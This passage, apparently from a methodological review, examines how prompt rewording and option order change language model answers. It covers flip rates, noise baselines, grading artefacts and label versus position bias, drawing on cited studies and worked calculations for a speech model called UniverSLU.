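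How a study treats unusable answers can change its flip rate considerably. In their study of X-ray questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded 3.2% to 8.7% of responses because they could not read a yes or no in them. Many of these were refusals or hedges such as "cannot determine". If a model answers "yes" to one wording and "cannot determine" to another, a radiologist would probably call that inconsistent, but it does not count as a flip.

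Flip rate and accuracy can also change separately after further training. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning reduced flips from 23 to 7 on 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, while right answers went from 133 to 130. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the training did nothing or slightly harmed the model.

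### Scoring a model on many prompts

Developers who do not need to follow individual items must still decide how to summarise the scores from many prompts. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue in *State of What Art?* that the choice depends on what the evaluation is for. They collected about 5,000 instruction paraphrases and used them to test 20 models on 39 tasks, producing some 6.5 million graded answers.

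Small edits sometimes had large and opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions for simple word tasks lowered the average accuracy of the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 by 28 points and raised that of the 3-billion-parameter version by 46. On all ten of these tasks, the models' rankings under different wordings agreed only weakly.

Mizrahi and colleagues propose the maximum over all prompts for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product, since that developer can choose the best one. They propose the average for a company that is presenting a new model to the public. A third score combines the two:

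combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a rhyming task, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model reached a maximum of 0.74, tied for the best of any model, but averaged only 0.17. Its combined score is therefore 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32.

The maximum score across prompts is easy to overestimate because each prompt was graded on only 100 items and some tasks had about 240 prompts. If every prompt had a true accuracy of 50% and the answers varied independently, the highest-scoring of 240 prompts would still reach about 64% by chance. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm the best prompt on new items.

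Multi-prompt evaluation avoids relying on one arbitrary wording, but these summaries are all computed from one score per prompt, so they do not replace the flip rate.

### Asking the same question twice

In the news-sorting experiment, some answers changed even when the prompt did not, because the models sampled words partly at random. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls this randomness) to zero makes a model pick the most probable token each time, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs varied between identical requests to services that should have been deterministic.

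To test the effect of rewording, researchers therefore also need to run one unchanged prompt as many times as there are wordings. Only changes beyond this baseline can be due to the wording.

The baseline variation between identical requests is sometimes small. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that score a robot's progress on a task from a recording. The researchers requested the same score ten times for each of 300 combinations of recording and instruction. The standard deviation averaged 0.09 across identical requests and 0.52 across paraphrases, so randomness can explain little of the variation between paraphrases.

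Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) report a less clear-cut case in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*. They gave three models 150 tasks that required calling a software function with the right arguments. When they ran each task ten times at temperature zero, the models switched between right and wrong answers on only one, three and four tasks. They then tried four slight changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or putting labels around the request. Accuracy barely changed, but some of the tasks the models got right were different.

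Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect of rewording was 11 to 58 times larger than the noise, but they calculate this ratio by dividing the standard deviation of differences on single tasks by that of differences in the whole score. An average over 150 tasks varies much less than the result on one task, so the ratio would be large even if rewording had no effect. Their published correlations and standard deviations allow a fairer comparison. The table shows how often a task was right in one run and wrong in the other.

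| Model | Two runs of the same prompt | Two different versions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.9% to 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 1.0% | 0.3% to 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 2.7% to 4.4% |

Changing the prompt clearly affected the small Llama model, and it affected Gemini two to three times as much as chance alone. For the larger Llama model, two versions of the prompt typically differed as much as two identical runs. Without the repeated runs, a researcher would have attributed all of that model's changed answers to the wording.

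Paraphrases can also serve as a baseline. Some experiments change one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's sex, to see whether it affects the answer. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares the effect of such a change with the effect of a paraphrase of similar size that keeps the meaning. If the model changes its answer just as often after the paraphrase, the experiment has not shown that the model responds to the patient's sex.

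For UniverSLU, the baseline would probably be close to zero. The researchers ran the model themselves, and in their settings they list only beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers and involves no random choice. A change in the prompt would therefore explain almost any changed answer.

### How many answers could have changed

Arora and colleagues did not publish a flip rate, but accuracy sets a limit on it. Ok and colleagues derive this limit in a larger analysis that splits option bias into the flip rate and the unevenness of the changing answers.

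Suppose a model answers N items under each of K prompts, with average accuracy A. It gives NK answers in all, of which NK(1 − A) are wrong. An item that flips has at least two different answers, and only one answer to each item is right, so every flipping item uses up at least one wrong answer. There can't be more flipping items than wrong answers. Dividing by N gives

flip rate ≤ min(1, K(1 − A))

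The flip rate is also never smaller than the spread in accuracy between the best and worst prompts. An item that does not flip is either right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt, so it can't contribute to that spread.

The upper limit, calculated from the UniverSLU results, varies widely between datasets. The scores for reordered options are averages over two orders, and those for unseen wordings are averages over five.

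| Dataset | Accuracy, two option orders | Most items that could flip | Accuracy, five unseen wordings | Most items that could flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands | 99.7% | 0.6% | 99.7% | 1.5% |
| Google Speech Commands | 99.1% | 1.8% | 99.1% | 4.5% |
| IEMOCAP | 74.2% | 51.6% | 73.5% | 100% |

On the two command datasets, the fourth premise is nearly guaranteed. The model was almost always right with each of these prompts, so its answers can rarely have changed from one prompt to another.

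On IEMOCAP, up to 51.6% of the emotion clips, or about 640 of 1,241, could have flipped between the two option orders. This would happen if the model got 48.4% of the clips right under both orders and each of the others right under exactly one. But the 74.2% accuracy is equally consistent with no flips, if the model missed the same 25.8% of the clips both times and gave the same wrong answer to each. Across the five wordings, any share of the items could have flipped, because five times the 26.5% error rate is more than 100%. With five prompts, every item can flip at any accuracy up to 80%.

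The true figure is very unlikely to be near the maximum, because a model usually has some clips it consistently gets wrong. Results from other models give a rough idea of what is plausible. In Faghih and colleagues' results, four combinations of model and benchmark had accuracy between 75% and 80% on the original questions, and their grades or answers were inconsistent across wordings on 12% to 34% of questions. Those were open-ended questions for text models, and UniverSLU had trained on the emotion task, so its flip rate may well be lower. Ok and colleagues found that less accurate models flipped more, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, which is another reason to expect more flips on emotions than on commands.

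The choice of test clips also adds uncertainty. The standard error of an accuracy A on N items is √(A(1 − A)/N). With A = 0.742 and N = 1,241, this is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

That figure is for a single score. The standard error of the difference between two prompts tested on the same clips is approximately √(b + c)/N, where b and c are the numbers of clips that changed in each direction, as in the ten-clip example. For simplicity, the seen and unseen scores are treated here as two single runs. If only the five or so clips behind the 0.4-point loss had changed, the standard error would be 0.18 points, about half the loss. If 500 clips had changed, it would be 1.8 points, and a 0.4-point loss could easily be chance. Without the flip rate, readers cannot tell whether rewording caused a tiny loss of accuracy or many changes in both directions.

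Anyone with the saved answers could settle this by counting the flips, without training another model. Publishing the answers for each clip would let others do the count.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of grading?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that the problem lies less with the models than with how evaluators read their answers. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They graded most of the answers in two ways.

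Their first method for multiple-choice questions was log-likelihood scoring, which takes as the model's answer the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text. This takes little compute, but it can pick the wrong answer when the prompt leads the model to begin its response with something other than an option. One of the 12 templates specifies an answer of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that followed this instruction would start with "I", not an option.

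In the second method, the model writes a normal answer and another language model, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether it matches the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92, so the models ranked in mostly the same order whichever template was used. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead gave similar results.

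Hua and colleagues write that Gemma-2's accuracy varied "by only 0.17" with the judge, but they also report a standard deviation of 0.005, and one of these numbers must be wrong. Twelve values with a range of 0.17 have the smallest standard deviation when one value is at each end and the other ten are exactly in the middle. The two end values are then 0.085 from the average, and the standard deviation is √(2 × 0.085² / 12), or about 0.035, which is seven times the reported value. The reported standard deviation is probably right, since it appears in a table with nearly the same value for both judges, and it allows a range of at most about 0.024. Hua and colleagues may have meant 0.017.

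With that correction, the result supports their argument even more strongly, because much of the variation in ARC-Challenge scores did come from the grading. The result also casts doubt on some of the earlier evidence, including Mizrahi and colleagues' results on the BIG-bench tasks, where an answer had to match the expected string exactly. But careful grading rules can avoid the problem without a judge. On MATH, where the rule-based grader recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same rank correlation, 0.959 and 0.965.

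The paper also reports a human check of whether individual answers were stable, and the results were less reassuring. Three students graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one answer for each of the 12 templates. The table shows how often the 12 answers to a question were all correct or all wrong.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
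| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's score hardly moved, switching templates changed whether the model was right on 14% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. People graded these answers, so a rigid matching rule can't explain the changes. Hua and colleagues interpret the table as further evidence that templates have "minimal impact on the answer correctness", which is a reasonable description of the ARC-Challenge results but not of the GPQA results.

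The 48% has a wide margin of error because it is 24 of only 50 questions. It also reflects more than paraphrasing, since the templates differ in their option labels and the answer format they request. A single grading error would spoil an otherwise perfect row of 12, although the graders used a majority vote to prevent this.

In another respect, the table understates instability, because a model that gives 12 different wrong answers to a question under the 12 templates still scores as consistent. This probably helps to explain the high figure for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. GPT-4.1-mini got only about 16% of these questions right in Faghih and colleagues' tests, so most of the questions on which it was consistent are probably ones it got wrong under every template.

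Better grading also stabilised the model rankings less on the hard questions. On GPQA, the rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.15 to 0.50, which still leaves a lot of disagreement about which model is best. The paper's headline figure of 0.90 for GPQA includes three commercial models that the log-likelihood method could not test. The claim that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artefact is therefore well supported for average scores on easy questions, but much less so for individual answers to hard ones.

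### The phrasing of the answers

Another weakness of log-likelihood scoring is its sensitivity to the wording of the options. A model that can answer a question correctly may still assign a low probability to the benchmark's phrasing of the answer. For example, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that their models assigned a higher probability to "speed of movement" than to "the rate of the motion".

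To separate knowledge from phrasing, the researchers trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on English texts, and others on Spanish translations of the same texts. They also trained an English model on texts translated into Spanish and back, which changes the wording but not the language. Models of the same size should have roughly the same knowledge, so they should score similarly on a fair test. But on ARC-Easy, the 1-billion-parameter English model scored 2.3 points higher than both the Spanish model and the back-translated English model.

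Their solution, called ParaEval, gives each option about five additional phrasings and scores it by the best of them:

score of option i = max over phrasings j of log P(phrasing j of option i | question)

The model's answer is the option with the highest score. With this method, the gap between English and Spanish on ARC-Easy fell from 2.3 points to 0.3, and the gap between the two English models fell to 0.1. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, the ordinary English model went from scoring 4.4 points above the back-translated one to 1.3 points below it. Larger open models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters, showed similar effects.

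Janeiro and colleagues also report that paraphrasing only the right answer raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 for the larger ones. They take this as evidence that many errors are mismatches of phrasing. But choosing the best of several phrasings for the right answer, while the wrong answers keep just one, can only raise the score, and would raise it even for a model that was guessing. The fairer comparison gives every option its best phrasing, and in that comparison the English models' accuracy sometimes fell. On HellaSwag it dropped by about three points, apparently because some wrong options were originally phrased so awkwardly that they were easy to reject.

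ParaEval is unsuitable as a test of robustness because it takes the maximum over the phrasings. It is meant to test whether a model knows a fact in at least one wording, and the researchers note that an average would instead measure whether the model recognises it in all of them. A model could score highly on ParaEval and still fail with most phrasings that a user might choose.

### When the wrong format is a failure

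This leaves open how to grade an answer with the right content in the wrong form. If the correct emotion is "angry" and the model writes "The speaker sounds angry", a person can use the answer, but a program that expects a single word or a number may fail.

The fairest rule is to consider what format the instruction specified and how the answer will be used. If the instruction didn't specify a format, as in several of Hua and colleagues' templates, which end with "Response:" or "Final answer:", penalising a full sentence is the evaluator's mistake. If it specified one and a program depends on it, an answer the program can't parse is a failure, even if a human or a language-model judge could work out what it meant. In Chen and colleagues' function-calling tests, malformed output caused 30% of the smallest model's failures and less than 1% of Gemini's. A lenient judge would have been wrong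 to accept these malformed calls, because software can't execute them.

It is better to report format and content errors separately, as Maiti and Chowdhury did. A model that misjudges more recordings may need better training, while a line of code might fix one that only adds extra words. The flip rate should treat an unreadable answer as a distinct answer, so that it includes changes from "yes" to something unreadable.

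UniverSLU avoids most of these difficulties because it answers with the number of an option, and Arora and colleagues report that it always gave a valid one. Lenient grading therefore can't explain its flat scores. If some of its answers to the emotion clips did change with the wording or the order of the options, strict grading wouldn't be the cause.

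## Why reordering options changes answers

Reordering the options often changes a model's answer, so the model isn't choosing purely by their content. Knowing why helps in judging whether results from two orders, as in the UniverSLU test, can represent results from all the others.

Experiments point to three causes. *Label bias* is a preference for an option label, such as A or 0, regardless of the option's content. *Position bias* is a preference for a position in the list, such as the first, regardless of the label or content there. The third cause is uncertainty, because neither preference can change an answer unless the model was already close to undecided.

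A rough formula shows how these combine. Suppose a model gives each option the score

score = c + a + p

and picks the highest, where c depends on the option's content, a on its label and p on its place. If "angry" beats "sad" by 0.3 on content, and the label 0 and the first place are together worth 0.5 more than the label 1 and the second place, the model picks whichever of the two emotions comes first. If "angry" leads by 2 on content, it wins from either place. Real preferences need not add up this neatly, and they can vary from question to question.

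### Telling labels from places

Ordinary reordering moves the contents of the options but keeps the labels in order, so A is always first and D is always last. An experimenter can therefore observe only the sum a + p. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, the researchers moved the right answer to each of the four positions. Some models avoided D, but the researchers note that this test can't show whether the letter or the last position was responsible.

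*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) separates a model's preference for certain option letters from its preference for certain positions. It first measures their combined effect by moving the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. Llama-30B's score rose from its usual 53.1% to 68.2% when every right answer was A, and fell to 41.2% when every right answer was D. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with C (74.2%) and worst with D (60.9%).

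They then changed the labels in two ways. In one experiment they shuffled them, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. In the other they removed them, and the model had to choose the text of an option. Label bias and position bias predict different results:

| Change to the prompt | With label bias only | With position bias only |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the contents | answers favour one letter, always in the same place | answers favour one place, always with the same letter |
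| Shuffle the labels | answers favour one letter, wherever it stands | answers favour one place, whatever its letter |
| Remove the labels | no preference remains | answers favour one place |

As a measure of bias, Zheng and colleagues computed accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four values. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo were:

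| Prompt | MMLU: deviation | MMLU: accuracy | ARC-Challenge: deviation | ARC-Challenge: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual labels | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Shuffled labels | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling the labels put each letter first equally often, so a preference for the first position could not favor one letter over another. The imbalance between letters still stayed about the same. Removing the labels eliminated most of the imbalance. Both results suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred certain letters rather than certain positions.

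That was not true of all 20 models in the study. Removing the labels left a pronounced bias in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B. It slightly increased the bias of two Llama 2 models on these benchmarks, perhaps because their label and position preferences had been cancelling each other out. Zheng and colleagues describe position bias as "somewhat present but quite irregular".

Without labels, the open models no longer picked a letter, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' full texts, a method that is sensitive to how each option is phrased. Part of the drop in bias may come from this change of method. Shuffling the labels is a cleaner test in that respect, although the odd-looking lists lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by three to four points.

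UniverSLU labels its options with numbers, which do little to reduce sensitivity to option order. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the letters with the numbers 1 to 4, GPT-3.5 Turbo's deviation was 3.8 on MMLU and 2.1 on ARC-Challenge. These values were somewhat lower than with letters but well above those without labels.

Labels can even reduce position bias. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions and decided where to put the right answer. When told to leave out the letters, they put it first more often. Writing a question is a different task from answering one, but the result is a reason not to assume that label bias is the main cause everywhere.

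### Position bias without any labels

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, studied Laya, a model that can't be biased toward particular option labels because it uses none. Laya reads the question and all the options at once, with a blank marker in front of each option. It scores each marker and picks the option with the highest score. They tested it on 951 questions that a language model had written and labelled. They presented the shorter option lists in every rotation (moving the last option to the front, then the next, and so on) and the 12-option lists in six random orders.

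Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of the questions when the options were reordered, and on 26.7% of those with 12 options. The overall figure includes questions in languages that this version of Laya handles poorly, but the rate was still 19.7% on English questions alone. The cause must be each option's position in the text. Laya's developers had noted that five identical options received scores up to 3.59 apart.

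Khan and L also trained a version in which all the options share the same position numbers and the network processes each option independently of the others. This version changed its answer on 0.5% of questions, compared with 7.2% for a version trained on the same data with the ordinary layout. Both were about 86% accurate. Almost all of the remaining order effect therefore came from the layout.

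Most language models are also sensitive to order because they use causal attention, which means that the network can use only earlier text when it processes a word. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested how this affects answers to reading-comprehension questions. Across 21 models, accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Models that read in both directions showed no such gap. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%.

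Causal attention explains why the passage should come before the options, but not directly why the order of the options matters. When the passage comes after the options, it is hidden from all four equally, yet scores fell 22.4 points when the right answer was A and only 9.9 when it was D. The models may have favored later letters when they could not use the passage well, though Ok and Lee attribute the difference to D being closer to the passage.

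Causal attention could still contribute to ordinary order effects. A model can interpret the second option in light of the first but not the first in light of the second, so each order produces different internal representations. These experiments did not test this plausible mechanism, and Laya's flips show that order effects also occur without causal attention. UniverSLU avoids the problem of the late passage because its decoder has access to the whole recording while it processes each option, but it still processes the options in a causal sequence.

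### Close calls

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) first proposed that uncertainty makes models sensitive to option order, in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five benchmarks. For each question, they used the known answer to find the orders that helped and hurt the model most. On a logic task, the gap between the resulting scores was 13 points for GPT-4 and 74 points for InstructGPT.

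These gaps are best understood as the share of questions that the model got right in some orders and wrong in others. No user would see gaps this large, since nobody picks the worst order for every question.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is undecided between two or three leading options, and that the order then affects which one it picks. For example, both models had trouble with a question asking what most items in shops are even during a sale, where the options include both "overpriced" and "expensive". The researchers also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. This figure would be more informative alongside the rate for questions whose answers stayed the same.

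The October 2026 analysis by Ok and colleagues separately measures how often answers change and which letters the changing answers favour. They show each question in every rotation of its options, so each of four options appears once under each letter. One of their examples asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The small model Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, so it was right only when A was heat.

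A question like this adds four answers to the count for A. A question with a stable answer adds one to each letter, because the chosen content visits each letter once. Only questions whose answers flip can therefore make the letter counts uneven. Let F be the flip rate, f the share of all answers that fall on a given letter, and g the same share among the flipping questions only. For each letter,

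f = (1 − F) × ¼ + F × g

Subtracting ¼ from both sides gives f − ¼ = F × (g − ¼). The standard deviation across the four letters therefore has the same form:

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × skew

where the skew is the standard deviation of g. Two invented models with 100 questions each, and so 400 answers, show why the distinction matters:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 20 | 80 |
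| Answers A, B, C, D on flipping questions | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 140, 60, 60, 60 |
| Answers A, B, C, D on stable questions | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| All answers | 160, 80, 80, 80 | 160, 80, 80, 80 |
| Flip rate | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Skew | 0.433 | 0.108 |
| Flip rate × skew | 0.087 | 0.087 |

The first model rarely changes its answer but always chooses A when it does. The second changes most of its answers, with only a mild lean towards A. Counting letters would show no difference between them. Similarly, two real models, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on one benchmark and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on another, had nearly the same unevenness but opposite combinations of flip rate and skew.

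Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. This is partly arithmetic, since a highly accurate model gives few wrong answers and so can't flip often. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was low enough to allow any flip rate.

Within each test, the questions that flipped were mostly close calls, where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities in the original order. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping one had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time (a median AUC of 0.85). Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because the figure was still 76% among questions the model got wrong in every order. Khan and L found a similar pattern in Laya, which changed its answer on 54% of the questions in its least confident third and 8% in its most confident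 third.

The skew, by contrast, followed the models' letter preferences. Ok and colleagues estimated these preferences from 5% of the questions and found that, on the rest, the answers that flipped leaned towards the same letters. Removing the estimated preference from each model's scores reduced the skew by about a third but the flip rate by only about 2%.

That last result shows the limits of the simple formula score = c + a + p. If each model had a fixed preference for each letter and place, removing it exactly would stop all the flips. Either the preference varies between questions or orders, or the estimate of it was too crude. Ok and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities, and they caution that their correlations do not prove that uncertainty causes the flips.

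When a question has no right answer, the order of the options also matters most if the choice is close. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investments with different returns and risks. Moving an option in the list changed how strongly a model preferred it, but changed the model's choice only when the investments were almost equally attractive.

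### Audio-language models

Lin and colleagues tested audio-language models, a setting closer to UniverSLU's. They moved the right answer to A, B, C and D in turn on three benchmarks, and also tested versions with spoken questions and options. Accuracy varied by about 5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Qwen2.5-Omni models, and by nearly 24 points for Phi-4-Multimodal, which favoured A and avoided D.

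Moving the answers also changed the models' rankings. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B could overtake Gemini on the audio benchmark MMAU. The two were only 0.2 points apart in the original order, so a very small bias was enough to reverse them. MMAU's original order also favours any model that leans towards A, because the right answer is at A in 38% of the questions used and at D in 13%.

The bias did not always come from the text model inside the audio model. Voxtral-Small's bias was much like that of the text model Mistral-Small, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's differed clearly from that of its text counterpart. Voxtral-Mini tended to be biased against D when the questions were written and toward it when they were spoken. Testing a model on text therefore can't establish its bias when the same options are spoken.

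Lin and colleagues also removed the option labels. On spoken MMAU questions, the mismatch between the positions Phi-4-Multimodal chose and the positions of the correct answers grew ninefold, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 39%. The mismatch barely changed for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and shrank for Voxtral-Mini. Label bias evidently wasn't the main problem for at least some of these models.

### Images and long lists

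Order effects can also be large when models classify images. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested models that read an image and a list of options and immediately choose a letter. On most datasets, reversing the list changed between 3.5% and 36% of four Qwen models' answers. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, it changed 30% to 45%. In smaller tests, it changed 1.7% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers on one dataset and 62% on another.

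Zhang found that sorting the options alphabetically makes the bias consistent but doesn't remove it. The model always receives the same list, but whichever option comes first in the alphabet still benefits from being listed first.

Position bias can increase as the list of options gets longer. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 numbered options, and up to 640 in some tests. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose options near the beginning. This pattern persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering to give the first option the highest number, so the models were favouring early positions rather than low numbers.

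The number of competing options mattered more to the decline than the length of the prompt. Adding about 7,500 tokens of irrelevant text barely affected accuracy on one dataset and lowered it by 3 to 8.5 points on another, which was not enough to account for the decline. As the number of options grew, the model's score for the right answer fell sharply, while the scores for the wrong ones stayed fairly level. This narrowed the gap between the right answer and its strongest competitor, so the order of the options could change the model's answer more often.

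On lists of 80 options, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4-mini both tended to choose early options, even though Llama 3.1 spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini concentrated its attention on later ones. The amount of attention each option received therefore did not explain the preference for early options.

### Does written reasoning remove the bias?

The models in many of these experiments had to answer immediately. Writing out its reasoning first might help a model compare the options more carefully and rely less on their order, but this made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo when Zheng and colleagues tried it in 2023.

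Newer models give more encouraging results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer through all four positions on MMLU and on versions of it in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points. "Step by step" means the prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

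| Model | English, immediate answer | English, step by step | Four other languages, step by step (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 15.3 | 5.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 8.6 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.8 | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 12.1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
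| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

In English, reasoning reduced the average gap from 8.0 to 3.5 points. It helped much less in other languages, and GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. Li, Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less biased, which is roughly true when the models reason first. But when the models answered immediately, the largest Qwen3 model did worse than the one with 8 billion parameters.

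They describe "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, as "nearly immune". The evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, and only DeepSeek-V3.2 had much room to improve, because DeepSeek-V4 already showed little bias in the same test without the thinking mode.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) provides stronger support with 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed whether GPT-5 was right on only five questions, compared with 11 for Claude Opus 4 and seven for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it changed whether they were right on 308 and 259 questions, or 30% and 25%. Writing out their reasoning in the same form as DeepSeek-R1 didn't make them stable.

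Ku attributes the small models' changes to randomness because gains and losses were about equal. Position bias could produce the same balance, since shuffling moves right answers into a favoured position about as often as out of it. Repeated runs are better evidence of randomness. When Ku gave the small models the same prompt five times, they chose the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of the questions.

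Position bias can also persist when reasoning improves accuracy. In tests by Lin, Seth and colleagues with long lists of options, answering step by step raised accuracy but did little to reduce the preference for early options.

Even strong models can be affected by order when the judgement is difficult. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original machine-learning research design with a copy that contained a deliberate flaw. They often chose the original in one order but not the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest order effects. Few of these cases were lucky guesses. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time. Even when models were right in both orders, several reasoned for longer and were less confident when the original came second.

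Ok and colleagues also ran their open models with step-by-step reasoning, but they report the skew for those runs, not the flip rate. More accurate models had a smaller skew, much as they did with immediate answers.

They tested three recent OpenAI models, which had to reply with a single letter, and repeated a prompt as a baseline. The table gives the share of 535 MMLU questions on which two answers differed.

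| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers reliably more often when the order changed than when it stayed the same.

### What two orders can show

UniverSLU's test used two orders, but four emotions can be listed in 24. Even a balanced sample of orders can miss many changes in answers. Ok and colleagues ran eight models on four-option questions in all 24 orders. On average, 37.7% of answers changed at least once across the four rotations, and 47.2% changed at least once across all 24 orders. Of the questions whose answers didn't change in the rotations, about one in ten had answers that changed in another balanced set of four orders.

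Testing only two option orders misses more order effects than testing all of them. Suppose a model labels a clip "angry" in 20 of the 24 possible orders and "sad" in the other four. Two different orders chosen at random would give the same answer 71% of the time, making the model's answer look stable.

The 12 keywords in Google Speech Commands can be listed in 479,001,600 orders. Testing them all is unnecessary, but putting each keyword in every place once takes 12 orders. The UniverSLU test used two, so each keyword appeared in at most two of the 12 places. UniverSLU's 99.1% accuracy means that few answers can have changed between those two orders, but accuracy could be lower with others.

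The emotion orders may have already appeared in the training data. Arora and colleagues trained the model with 15 wordings and three random orders for each. The training data would have included about 21 of the 24 possible emotion orders on average if they drew new orders for every wording, but only three if they reused the same ones. For the 12 keywords, it could have included at most 45 orders in either case.

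Comparing total accuracy across orders is also a weak test when every clip has the same options. Zhang points out that a fixed list makes a preference for a position look like a preference for a class. If UniverSLU tended to choose option 0 when unsure, it would choose "sad" too often when sad was listed first and "angry" too often when angry was. Extra correct answers for one emotion could offset those lost on the others, leaving total accuracy near 74%. Separate scores for each emotion under each order would reveal the bias.

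Because UniverSLU's numbers always follow the order of the list, its test also can't separate label bias from position bias. Four prompts would be enough to do so:

| Prompt | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 neutral | 1 happy | 2 sad | 3 angry |
| 2 | 2 happy | 3 neutral | 0 angry | 1 sad |
| 3 | 3 sad | 2 angry | 1 neutral | 0 happy |
| 4 | 1 angry | 0 sad | 3 happy | 2 neutral |

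Each emotion appears once in every place and once with every number, and each number appears once in every place. Among clips whose answers change, the model has a label bias if its answers favour one number and a position bias if they favour one place. UniverSLU would be unfamiliar with out-of-sequence numbers, which might lower its accuracy, as shuffled letters did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the researchers would also need to test the four emotion orders with ordinary numbering.

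## Methods that make answers steadier

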